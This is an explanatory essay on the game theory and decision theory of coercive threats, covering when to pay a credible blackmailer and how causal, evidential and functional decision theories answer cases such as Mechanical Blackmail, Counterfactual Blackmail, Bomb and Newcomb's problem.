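# Whether to pay a credible threat, and why the best answer can change once the threat has been made

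## The basic threat and the two moments of choice

In a coercive threat, one party announces that it will harm another unless the other pays or obeys. Blackmail, kidnapping for ransom, nuclear deterrence and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) all take this form. Economists and military strategists began to analyse threats formally in the 1950s, and philosophers who study rational choice later took up the problem. Threats interest them largely because a sensible person takes the smaller of two losses, but being known to do so makes that person a good target for threats.

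The threatener makes the demand, and the target must pay or refuse. A threat is credible when the target has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out after a refusal. Economists call a judgement made before the threat exists *ex ante* and one made after the threat is received *ex post*.

### The game and its solution

The simplest version has three moves. The threatener either sends a threat or leaves the target alone. A target who receives a threat either pays a sum d, here $1,000, or refuses. Payment ends the game. After a refusal the threatener moves again, and either inflicts a harm that costs the target H, here $1,000,000, or walks away. Inflicting the harm usually takes effort or risks arrest, and c denotes the threatener's loss from doing so.

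Game theorists solve this kind of game by backward induction, which means starting at the last move and working backward. By the last move the target has already refused, so the threatener won't get the $1,000 whatever happens next. Inflicting the harm costs c and walking away costs nothing, so a threatener who cares only about money walks away. The target foresees this and refuses. The threatener foresees the refusal and so has no reason to send the threat.

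Now suppose the threatener has made walking away cost it more than c. It would then inflict the harm at the last move if the target refused, so the target pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. The threatener expects this and sends the threat. Changing what the threatener would do at the last move reverses the result, even though that move is never reached in either case.

Both versions assume that a target who pays will be safe. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, question this for states that buy off an aggressor. No outside authority enforces the bargain, so the aggressor can take a lump sum and then ask for more. They find that a steady stream of payments works better, because the aggressor then has future income to lose.

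### After the threat has arrived

A real target seldom knows what the threatener will do at the last move. Let s be the probability that the threatener carries out the threat after a refusal. Refusing then costs sH on average and paying costs d, so paying is better when

d < sH, or equivalently s > d/H.

With the sums above, d/H is one in a thousand. A target who sees a 2 per cent chance of the harm faces an expected loss of $20,000 from refusing, twenty times the price of paying. A threatener can do the same arithmetic. If the target gives the threat a 2 per cent chance, any demand below $20,000 is worth paying, and a threatener whom people find hard to believe can compensate by asking for less. (If some risk r of the harm remains even after payment, the comparison becomes d < (s − r)H, and the case for paying weakens.)

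The threshold goes back to lectures on coercion that the economist Daniel Ellsberg gave in Boston in March 1959. One of them, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (reprinted by RAND in 1968), sets out a payoff matrix in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. One of its examples is a New York bank robbery. *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, by the mathematician Bill Casselman, recounts that an elderly woman passed the teller a note threatening to throw acid in his face, and he handed over $3,420. The teller had to weigh how bad the punishment would be and how likely it was if he refused.

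Casselman puts illustrative numbers into the matrix. The 0 and the 100 only set the scale, and the loss from complying must lie between them, or the situation would not be extortion. The right-hand column gives the losses in the $1,000 game.

| Outcome for the target | Casselman's illustration | The $1,000 game |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, and the threatener does nothing | 0 | $0 |
| Pays | 20 | $1,000 |
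| Refuses, and the threatener inflicts the harm | 100 | $1,000,000 |
| Probability of harm above which paying is better | 1/5 | 1/1,000 |

Ellsberg called the probability in the bottom row the critical risk. He defined it formally for a different decision in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), as the probability of an American nuclear attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. He calculated it by dividing the loss from striking first by the loss from being attacked, both measured against a baseline of no war. Replacing "striking first" with "paying" gives d/H. He did not suppose that anyone could compute it exactly in practice. The payoffs and probabilities are subjective estimates, which is why he called successful blackmail an art.

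### Before any threat exists

Go back to a time when the threatener has not yet chosen a victim. The target cannot yet choose between losing $1,000 and risking $1,000,000. It can only settle how it would respond. Let a be the probability that a target who would pay receives a threat, and b the probability that a target who would refuse receives one. A payer expects to lose ad and a refuser expects to lose bsH. Refusing is the better policy when

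bsH < ad.

Suppose that payers face a 50 per cent chance of a threat (a = 0.5), that refusers face a 1 per cent chance (b = 0.01), and that the threatener carries out 2 per cent of refused threats (s = 0.02). The policy of paying costs 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 on average, and the policy of refusing costs 0.01 × 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $200, so refusing is better by $300. But if a refuser is threatened anyway, refusing costs an expected $20,000 and paying costs $1,000. The three probabilities and the target's view of money are the same as before, and the only change is that the target now knows it has been threatened.

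The conflict does not arise for every threat. The following table keeps a and b as they are and varies s.

| Chance that the threatener carries out the threat | Expected cost after the threat: pay / refuse | Expected cost before any threat: policy of paying / of refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $1,000 / $500 | $500 / $5 | Refuse at both times |
| 2% | $1,000 / $20,000 | $500 / $200 | Refuse beforehand, pay afterwards |
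| 10% | $1,000 / $100,000 | $500 / $1,000 | Pay at both times |

In general, the two tests disagree when s lies between d/H and (a/b) × d/H, or between 0.1 and 5 per cent in this example. This range is wider when refusers receive far fewer threats than payers. If threateners cannot tell refusers from payers, a equals b, so the range disappears and a policy of refusal gains nothing. If refusers never receive threats, b is zero and refusal is the better policy even when the harm would be certain to follow a refusal.

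Between those extremes, the condition for refusing is stricter than the slogan "never pay" implies. If a threatener is certain to carry out its threats, refusing is the better policy only if b is below a/1,000. When a is 50 per cent, refusing is better only if fewer than one refuser in two thousand receives a threat.

A threatener has a reason to keep b low. It collects d from a payer, but it can expect to gain nothing from a refuser, and it loses something if it carries out the threat. To keep b low, though, it must know whether a target would pay. It can learn this from a public commitment or the target's reputation, or by being good at predicting what the target will do.

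### What makes a threat credible

So far s has been a given number, but it depends on the last move. Ellsberg observed that threats are inherently implausible at that point, because carrying one out usually leaves the threatener worse off. Thomas Schelling remarks in *The Art of Commitment* that some threats are believable on their own, while others have to be made believable. Elsewhere he distinguishes warnings from threats in the strict sense. A warning tells the other side about something the speaker would want to do anyway, as when a shopkeeper says that he calls the police on thieves. A threat in the strict sense announces an act that the speaker would rather not perform when the time comes. In the basic game, the sign of c distinguishes the two. A threatener who would profit from the harm is issuing a warning, and payment will stop it only if the payment is worth more than that profit.

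Threats in the strict sense need a commitment, an advance arrangement that removes or penalises a later choice. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) illustrates this with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who wants to pay $16,000, and the seller knows both facts. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 including the forfeit, more than the house is worth to him. He can show the seller the bet instead of bluffing, and the seller must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

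Schelling also saw how such devices fail. The seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. If the other side cannot see a commitment, it only reduces the flexibility of the person who made it. And if both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions before either hears from the other, there is no sale. Other devices are harder to undo. A buyer can send an agent who has no authority to go above $16,000 and no way to get new instructions in time, or can publicly stake a reputation so that any concession would visibly damage it. Appearing irrational also helps. In Schelling's example, a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Ellsberg's list of techniques overlaps with Schelling's. It includes binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational,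 and appearing (or being) irrational.

Targets can use the same devices. In the basic game's worked example, a target facing a threat loses $1,000 by paying and an expected $20,000 by refusing, so a penalty for paying must exceed $19,000 to make refusing cheaper. If the harm were certain, the penalty would have to exceed $999,000.

Game theory had no good way to express these points when Schelling wrote. According to Roger Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), most work in the 1950s dealt with cooperative games and recorded only what each group of players could guarantee itself by acting together, which leaves out the order of moves. John Nash had proposed another solution in 1951, now called the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of plans in which each player's plan is a best reply to the others'. But a Nash equilibrium can include an empty threat. In the version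 of the game where the threatener has not bound itself, "threaten, and inflict the harm after a refusal" forms a Nash equilibrium with "pay". The target prefers losing $1,000 to losing $1,000,000, and the threatener collects without having to inflict the harm. But if the target did refuse, the threatener would not carry out its plan.

In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten ruled out equilibria of this kind with a stricter requirement, subgame perfection. Each player's plan must be the best available from every point in the game onward, including points that the players never reach. In any game with a fixed last move, backward induction finds the equilibria that meet this requirement. Myerson traces the idea to Schelling's influence. In 1964 Selten had noted that Schelling's questions about how people commit themselves to threats and promises had no place in the cooperative game theory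 of the day.

Subgame perfection rules out empty threats, and it also rules out the target's plan to refuse a threatener who has bound itself to inflict the harm. "Never threaten" and "refuse every threat" form a Nash equilibrium in that version of the game, because the threatener would lose c by threatening and the target loses nothing by planning to refuse if no threat comes. But a target who did receive a threat would do better to pay, so the plan is not subgame perfect, for the same reason that an empty threat isn't. To get the benefits of refusing, the target must be bound to refuse, just as the threatener must be bound to inflict the harm.

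Schwarz and Sonin report that a blackmailer who cannot commit to carrying out a threat, and who can inflict the harm only once or a fixed number of times, gets nothing in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. On the last occasion, inflicting the harm would leave the blackmailer worse off, so the target will not pay to avoid it, and the same then holds for each earlier occasion. Their aggressor does far better if it can visibly take an action that has only a small probability of leading to war, which they compare to shooting over someone's head. Such actions are one reason to treat s as a probability rather than a yes or no.

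### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the best choice in advance but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. In the mid-1950s, the American economist Robert Strotz studied how this problem arises for a single person. His consumer plans how to spread spending over the coming years, then abandons the plan without any new information, because pleasures weigh more heavily once they are close. Strotz described how the consumer can cope by either binding himself now or restricting himself to plans he will later be willing to follow.

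Strotz's consumer changes his mind because his priorities shift with the date. The target of a threat cares about money in the same way throughout, but Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that time inconsistency can arise even when preferences stay the same. Their subject was government policy, and their simplest example is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses stand, the government's best choice is to build costly dams and levees. People know this, so they build houses there, and the army's engineers then build the dams. If people had known that no protection would come, they would have stayed away.

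Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later choices will follow the same principle. "Protect the houses once they are there" and "pay once the threat is there" are both consistent in this sense. They compare the consistent policy with the best one in a two-period model. The consistent policymaker ignores how the later policy affects other people's earlier decisions. This is harmless only if those decisions do not respond to the policy or do not affect the outcome.

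The omitted effect is easy to find in the threat game. The advantage of the refusing policy, ad − bsH, can also take the form

(a − b)d − b(sH − d).

The term (a − b)d is the saving from threats that are never made, and b(sH − d) is the extra loss from threats that are made anyway. In the worked example they are $490 and $190, and the difference is the $300 found earlier. A target who has already received the threat can no longer save any of the $490. The only amount left to consider is sH − d, which favours paying by $19,000.

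Someone who pays is therefore not being short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott make the same point about governments. Their consistent policymaker takes the entire future into account and still does worse than one who follows a rule, because nothing makes the later decision-maker consider how expectations about its choice affected earlier behaviour. Those expectations don't have to be perfectly accurate. Their argument requires only partial predictability, and the threat game requires only that a exceeds b.

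The flood plain is an easier case than most threats, though. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), if the government can commit itself to offering no protection, nobody settles on the plain, so no town floods. That corresponds to b = 0. A target whose refusal deters most threateners but not all of them will sometimes suffer the harm.

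### Policies, predictors and decision theories

A policy is a rule that specifies an action for each thing the agent might observe. The action can be the same in every case, as in "no flood relief, period" from the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, or it can vary with circumstances, as in "pay demands under $500 and refuse the rest". A disposition is a settled tendency to act in a certain way, which others may be able to detect even if the agent never announced it.

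A predictor is a party that forecasts the target's reply and acts on the forecast. A threatener who predicts well can leave refusers alone even if they haven't publicly committed to refusing.

A target who has received a threat must still decide whether to act on the comparison between d and sH or on the policy that looked best before the threat was made. A decision theory is a general account of how to rank an agent's possible acts, and the main theories differ in what the agent may treat as depending on its choice.

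Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause. For example, a student deciding whether to study tonight considers how studying could improve next week's exam result but gives last month's exam no weight, because studying now cannot change that result.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, given everything it has observed so far. If the student has not yet seen last month's result, studying tonight may be a sign that she is diligent and therefore probably passed, which counts in favour of studying. Once she has seen the result, she learns nothing more about it from whether she studies tonight.

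An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure, and chooses the output that would have the best results wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Two copies of a program give the same answer to the same input, so an agent that knows it is one of them chooses as if it were deciding for both. It treats an accurate prediction of its choice the same way, even one made before it began to deliberate.

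## A blackmailer who predicts the reply

Being disposed to refuse helps a target only if threateners can tell. In *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper that introduced FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a case called Mechanical Blackmail, in which the blackmailer can always tell whether the target would refuse.

### The two cases

The blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the target. She has written a program that would publish it online, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it herself, and it will stop only if the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She would like the money but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are always right. As soon as the program starts, it sends the target a blackmail letter. Should a target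 who receives the letter pay?

The program makes the last move of the basic game in the blackmailer's place. The harm is certain to follow a refusal (s = 1), so the target needn't wonder whether she is bluffing. But she gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if it refuses, so she profits on average only if the chance of payment is above 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 99.9 per cent. She therefore has a strong reason not to threaten anyone she expects to refuse.

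Yudkowsky and Soares adapted the case from Counterfactual Blackmail, a problem in Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. In that problem, an AI system has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher has obtained its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market, losing the AI system and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus stays inactive for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the AI system can stop it from activating. The researcher is very risk-averse and deploys the virus only if quite sure of being paid.

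The structure is the same, but the demand is now two thirds of the harm instead of a thousandth. This doesn't change the choice for a target who already faces certain harm, since $100 million is still less than $150 million, but it matters a great deal once the predictor can make mistakes.

### With the letter in hand

The blackmailer has already made her prediction and the program is already running, so a CDT agent treats both as settled. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so the agent pays.

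One might expect an EDT agent to refuse, because the blackmailer leaves refusers alone and it would be good news to be one of them. But the letter has already revealed what the blackmailer predicted. Given the letter, a refusal is no longer a sign that she stayed away. It is only a sign that the agent is about to lose $1,000,000, so the EDT agent pays too. (Strictly speaking, if the predictor never errs, a refusal after a letter has probability zero, and EDT has no expected value to assign to it. A tiny chance of error removes this difficulty.)

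An FDT agent considers what its decision procedure outputs when the input is "a blackmail letter has arrived". The blackmailer's prediction depends on that output, so when the agent imagines a different output, it also imagines a different prediction. If the procedure outputs "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and runs the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", she foresees this and never runs the program, and the agent loses nothing. The agent refuses because it prefers losing nothing to losing $1,000.

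An FDT agent makes this comparison while looking at the letter, which can seem like ignoring the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agent does use the letter. CDT and EDT agents use it to rule out every possibility in which no letter came, whereas an FDT agent uses it to identify the output it is now choosing, which is its response to a letter and not its behaviour on a day without one.

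CDT and EDT agents can see the trouble coming. Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, either of them would buy a binding commitment to refuse, because the commitment would lead her to predict a refusal. It would be worth up to $1,000 to them, the amount that they otherwise expect to lose. (A commitment made after the prediction is another matter, at least for CDT.)

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to refuse, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had, which saves the foresight and expense of a real commitment. They also expect a correct decision theory to recommend its own use, whereas causal decision theory recommends that its followers stop using it for future problems of this kind. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that result and hold that time inconsistency can be rational.

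### Choosing a policy before looking

Soares and Fallenstein explain the refusal in terms of policies. Under most decision theories, an agent updates its beliefs on what it has observed and then chooses the best act. An agent can instead choose the policy that looked best before it observed anything, and then do what that policy prescribes for the observation it has made.

In Counterfactual Blackmail, the agent has to decide only if it sees the virus, so it has two policies to compare. If its policy is to pay, the researcher foresees this and deploys the virus, and the agent loses $100 million. If its policy is to refuse, the researcher never deploys the virus and the agent loses nothing, so refusing is the better policy. If the agent then sees the virus anyway, it follows that policy and refuses.

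Such an agent is called updateless because it chooses a policy before it updates on anything. It can always imitate an agent that updates, by adopting a policy that responds to each observation in the same way. But an agent that always updates can't always imitate an updateless one, because it can't stick to a policy that looks bad given what it has just seen. So, judged in advance, an updateless agent never does worse than one that updates, and sometimes does better.

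CDT can also be made updateless. This version evaluates policies from a time before the researcher's prediction, when the agent's policy can still causally influence that prediction, so it also refuses. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, combines policy selection with FDT's central idea that an agent should treat its choice as the output of an algorithm that others may also run or predict. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects policies. As far as they can tell, it differs from the simpler version only in some problems with several agents.

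### When the predictor makes mistakes

Suppose the blackmailer always threatens payers but sometimes threatens a refuser by mistake, with probability e. Judged in advance, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is better when

e × $1,000,000 < $1,000, or equivalently e < 0.1%.

This is the condition bsH < ad from the basic game, with a and s both equal to 1 and e in place of b.

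| Chance that a refuser receives the letter | Expected cost of a policy of paying | Expected cost of a policy of refusing | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | Refuse |
| 0.011% | $1,000 | $110 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | Refuse |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Either |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares consider an error rate of 0.0009, or 0.09 per cent. Their FDT agent refuses at that rate, even after it has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. They then write that it would pay if the chance of error were "0.011%", which must be a slip for 0.11 per cent. At 0.011 per cent, a policy of refusing costs only $110, so the case for refusing is much stronger than at 0.09 per cent. At 0.11 per cent, refusing costs $1,100 and paying becomes the better policy.

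The $100 advantage of refusing at a 0.09 per cent error rate is an average over very unequal outcomes. Of 10,000 payers, all receive the letter and lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. Of 10,000 refusers, about nine receive it and lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in total, while the rest lose nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to stand for how much an outcome matters to the agent, so the $1,000,000 already includes any special dislike of ruin. If the sums were ordinary money, many people would reasonably want a lower error rate before risking such a loss.

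The blackmailer also has a reason to keep e low. Suppose half of her possible targets would pay and half would refuse. She collects $1,000 from each payer and loses e × $1,000,000 on average for each refuser, so she makes money only if e is below 0.1 per cent. Her break-even rate matches the target's because publication costs them the same amount. If refusers outnumber payers, she has to be even more accurate.

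In Counterfactual Blackmail, the demand is so large that refusing is the better policy even against a poor predictor. If the researcher mistakenly deploys the virus against a fraction e of refusers, paying and refusing cost the same when e × $150 million = $100 million, which gives e = 2/3. An updateless agent would therefore refuse even if e were one half. The case for refusing depends on the predictor's skill and on the size of the demand relative to the harm, and it is weakest when the demand is very small.

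### A letter that a refuser should never receive

If the blackmailer always predicts correctly, she never sends a letter to someone who would refuse to pay. FDT's advice to refuse therefore covers a situation that only agents who don't follow it will face. The advice still matters, though a critic may call it idle, because the blackmailer decides whether to send a letter by predicting what the target would do with it.

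CDT agents also consider impossible situations. A CDT agent pays because it believes that refusing would cost it $1,000,000. To imagine refusing, it has to imagine that a blackmailer who never errs has made an error. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that both theories rely on impossible scenarios, but that in practice only FDT agents escape blackmail.

Soares and Fallenstein also describe the updateless agent as acting as if it could not tell whether it is really observing the virus or is merely part of the researcher's prediction. The researcher has to predict what the agent would do on seeing the virus, and an accurate model of the agent would reason as the agent does. If the reasoning is happening inside that model, a refusal keeps the researcher from deploying the real virus.

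Some defenders of FDT take the thought more literally. In a comment on Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a reader quotes one who claims that a person who refuses to pay is very likely a hypothetical version of themselves. Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

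Taken literally, the claim depends on how the blackmailer makes her predictions. If she runs a detailed simulation, the target might be the simulated version. Even a CDT agent could then have a reason to refuse if it cares about the real target, because its refusal would cause the blackmailer to leave that target alone. But if she relies on a few notes about the target's past behaviour, the target can't be a simulation of hers. The argument for choosing a policy in advance works just as well for a target who knows that it is real.

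### Schwarz's objection and his proud target

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critical essay, points out that hardly any academic decision theorists accept FDT. Schwarz gives a simple reason. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, so she might blackmail even a committed refuser. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't earn you a useful reputation. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT, you should refuse because refusers are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz considers this irrelevant because the blackmail has already happened and you can no longer avoid it.

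The tiny demand makes paying look sensible, but it also means that the predictor must be more accurate for refusing to be the better policy. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the break-even error rate is one in a million, and an FDT agent would pay any blackmailer who errs more often than that. If she errs less often, a million refusers would lose less in total than a million payers who gave her $1 each. That is a good reason to want to be a refuser, but Schwarz is asking what to do once the letter has come. He admits that neither side can prove its answer from premises that the other would accept.

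In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz agrees that people should bind themselves in advance when doing so would help, but he does not think the value of commitments settles the question either. On his account, a person who has bound themselves makes no decision when the time comes and carries out the earlier plan like an automaton. A rational agent might therefore end up refusing to pay, but could never rationally decide to refuse after receiving the letter.

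Elias Schmied uses much the same distinction to defend the behaviour that FDT recommends. His essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* treats refusing as a way of cooperating with one's past self rather than as a matter of decision theory. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit to refusing before the blackmailer makes her prediction. A person can therefore make one general commitment today, to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to. Schmied argues that this leads to the same conduct as FDT, while critics can still call that conduct irrational. In *Decision theory and metaphysics* he also defends the metaphysical assumptions behind views like FDT. The commitment proposal is less help to someone who never made the commitment and has already received the letter. FDT advises that person to refuse too, which is the advice Schwarz rejects.

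Schwarz suggests a different way to build an agent that blackmailers avoid, which is to keep CDT but change what the agent wants. Suppose the target is proud or vengeful, and would rather bring the blackmailer down with it than submit. Refusing then has the best effects by the target's own standards, even after the letter arrives. In Mechanical Blackmail, the pride would have to be worth more than $999,000 to the target, like the penalty for paying in the basic game. A blackmailer who recognises such pride stays away. Schwarz's proud target acts rationally throughout, unlike the agent in Derek Parfit's argument that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally.

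The proposal fits how people behave, since many care about their integrity and about punishing those who treat them unfairly. But strong pride leads to refusal whether the blackmailer's error rate is 0.01 per cent or 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, a policy of refusing loses an average of $500,000 to save $1,000, so an FDT agent would pay. The target must also have this pride before the letter arrives, because someone who cares only about money cannot then follow advice to care about something else.

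### Which kind of success counts

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that its agents get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on whom one compares. Among people who have received the letter, CDT agents pay and lose $1,000, while FDT agents refuse and lose $1,000,000. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also includes those who would have refused but never received a letter.

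Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats this kind of dispute as a question about how to design an experiment. A drug trial measures how a result depends on what the researchers vary, and a thought experiment about decisions can vary either the acts or the decision theories. Greene's main example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take only a closed box or also take a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. If the experimenter holds the prediction fixed and varies the act, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If the experimenter gives agents different decision theories and lets the predictor respond to each, those who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000 and those who take both usually leave with $1,000.

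In Mechanical Blackmail, an experiment on acts would give every target a letter and show that paying saves $999,000. An experiment on decision theories would start before the predictions and, at an error rate of 0.09 per cent, show that refusers do better by an average of $100. Both experiments measure cause and effect. Greene defends the experiment on theories as a guide to rational choice because it ties rationality more closely to success.

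Schwarz would instead compare how theories perform across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, though he concedes that he cannot prove it is the right one. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear whether they are assessing acts, agents or decision procedures. He illustrates the difference with chess, where checkmate defines winning but players do better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. Likewise, the best decision procedure may not always recommend the best act. So even if FDT is right about what kind of agent to build, it could be wrong about what someone who has already received the letter should do.

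### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection uses a case with no blackmailer and higher stakes. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict its choice. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and put nothing there if she predicted Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

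According to MacAskill, FDT tells the agent to take Left. If the agent's procedure outputs "Left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and put nothing in the box, so the agent saves $100. Judged in advance, that policy carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. FDT would recommend Right only if burning to death were worse for the agent than losing $100 trillion trillion.

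MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of its situation and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. The agent in Bomb can see the bomb, so it should pay the $100. Refusing in Mechanical Blackmail violates the same principle, since the target knows from the letter exactly what will happen if it pays and if it refuses.

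*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends FDT by arguing that such objections overlook part of the problem, the link between the agent's choice and the prediction. But MacAskill's case includes both that link and the one time it fails, and his agent knows that it is facing the failure.

The blog essay *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* argues that Bomb merely adds a gruesome outcome to an old disagreement. An FDT agent dies only if it is extremely unlucky. The essay compares MacAskill's objection to blaming someone for accepting a bet on a fair coin that pays $100 for heads and costs $10 for tails, after stipulating that the coin will land tails. The comparison is imperfect, because the gambler doesn't know how the coin will land, while the agent in Bomb has seen the bomb.

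The essay's main argument, which does not need the comparison, is that CDT and EDT have to give up principles at least as attractive as MacAskill's. It adapts a case by the philosopher Jack Spencer to show this. An agent chooses one of three boxes, and Box 3 always contains $40. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take Box 3, he put $50 in each of the others. If he expected Box 1 or Box 2, he left that box empty and put $100 in the other. Boxes 1 and 2 therefore always hold $100 between them. A CDT agent treats the contents as fixed, so it expects at least $50 from one of these two boxes and never takes Box 3. Because the predictor is reliable, the agent almost always gets nothing.

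Suppose that, before the predictor has done anything, the agent can accept $10 instead of playing. A CDT agent foresees that it would probably win nothing, so it takes the $10, even though it could have played and collected $40 from Box 3. EDT avoids this mistake but makes another. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent takes only the closed box if it doesn't know what is inside, but would take both if it did. It would therefore pay almost $999,000 not to be told the contents, although it could hear them and still take only the closed box.

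The essay concludes that FDT's violation of a principle like Guaranteed Payoffs is the most acceptable of these drawbacks. That weakens the case that Bomb is a decisive objection to FDT, but it does not make refusal the only alternative to CDT and EDT. According to the essay, David Gauthier held that it is rational to abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave one worse off than never having made it. An agent who follows this rule would pay the $100 in Bomb. Under the same rule, a target who has committed to refusing should pay once the letter arrives, because an uncommitted target would lose only $1,000. But a blackmailer who predicts accurately would foresee this and send the letter, so Gauthier's rule gives no protection against her.

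### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

An FDT agent that refuses must also consider what would have happened if its decision procedure had output "pay". Yudkowsky and Soares treat the procedure as a mathematical function, whose output for a given input is as fixed as the sum of 6288 and 1048, so the agent has to suppose something mathematically false. They say the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of such reasoning.

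Schwarz thinks the drawback might be fatal. In mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so from the false statement "the procedure outputs 'pay'" one could derive both that the blackmailer sends the letter and that she doesn't. It is also unclear whether FDT would still give the same answers to other problems if it gave a different answer to this letter. If it wouldn't, an agent might refuse here because of the benefits of a different choice somewhere else. MacAskill adds that a world in which arithmetic were different would probably have no atoms in it.

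Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, without knowing whether that supposition is contradictory. An FDT agent needs to know only how this predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's own procedure had a different output, which doesn't require a general theory of impossible suppositions, and people are fairly good at thinking about how others anticipate them. Soares and Fallenstein, who take a similar approach, acknowledge that no fully satisfactory formal account exists.

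The problem may be easier to avoid in Mechanical Blackmail, because the calculation uses only the rates at which payers and refusers receive letters. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who refuses", which involves no mathematical falsehood. The comparison between $1,000 and $900 then works as before. His other objection remains, because a target who already has the letter still has no new reason to think about those rates.

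How the blackmailer makes her predictions matters more in practice. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. A blackmailer could likewise write to everyone in a town where nearly all residents pay. Her predictions would usually be right, but they would not depend on how each resident reasons, so refusing would not have prevented the letter. On the most natural reading of FDT, a resident who gets the letter should then pay.

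MacAskill objects that there is no sharp line between a crude statistical rule and a detailed model of the target. Somewhere between them, FDT's recommendation must switch from "pay" to "refuse", and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical difference could matter so much. The switch would be less strange if the blackmailer's prediction could depend on the target's decision by degrees. As the blackmailer's model improved, refusers would receive fewer letters, and the recommendation would change at the point where refusing and paying led to equal losses on average. But FDT would need a way to measure this dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares list even detecting it as an open problem.

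### What makes a problem fair

No decision theory does best in every conceivable situation, since someone could always fine people for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in what they call fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the dilemma at hand. They still count a problem as fair if the outcome depends on predictions of that behaviour. Mechanical Blackmail is fair by this definition because the blackmailer cares whether the target will pay, not how it decides.

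Schwarz answers that followers of CDT can use the same words to reach the opposite verdict. For them, the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the closed box, which the agent can't control, and a target who already has the letter is in the same position. His counterexample, from the essay on binding, is Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in this version. Doing so gives $1,001,000 to those who would have taken both in the original and $1,000 to those who would have taken one. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original.

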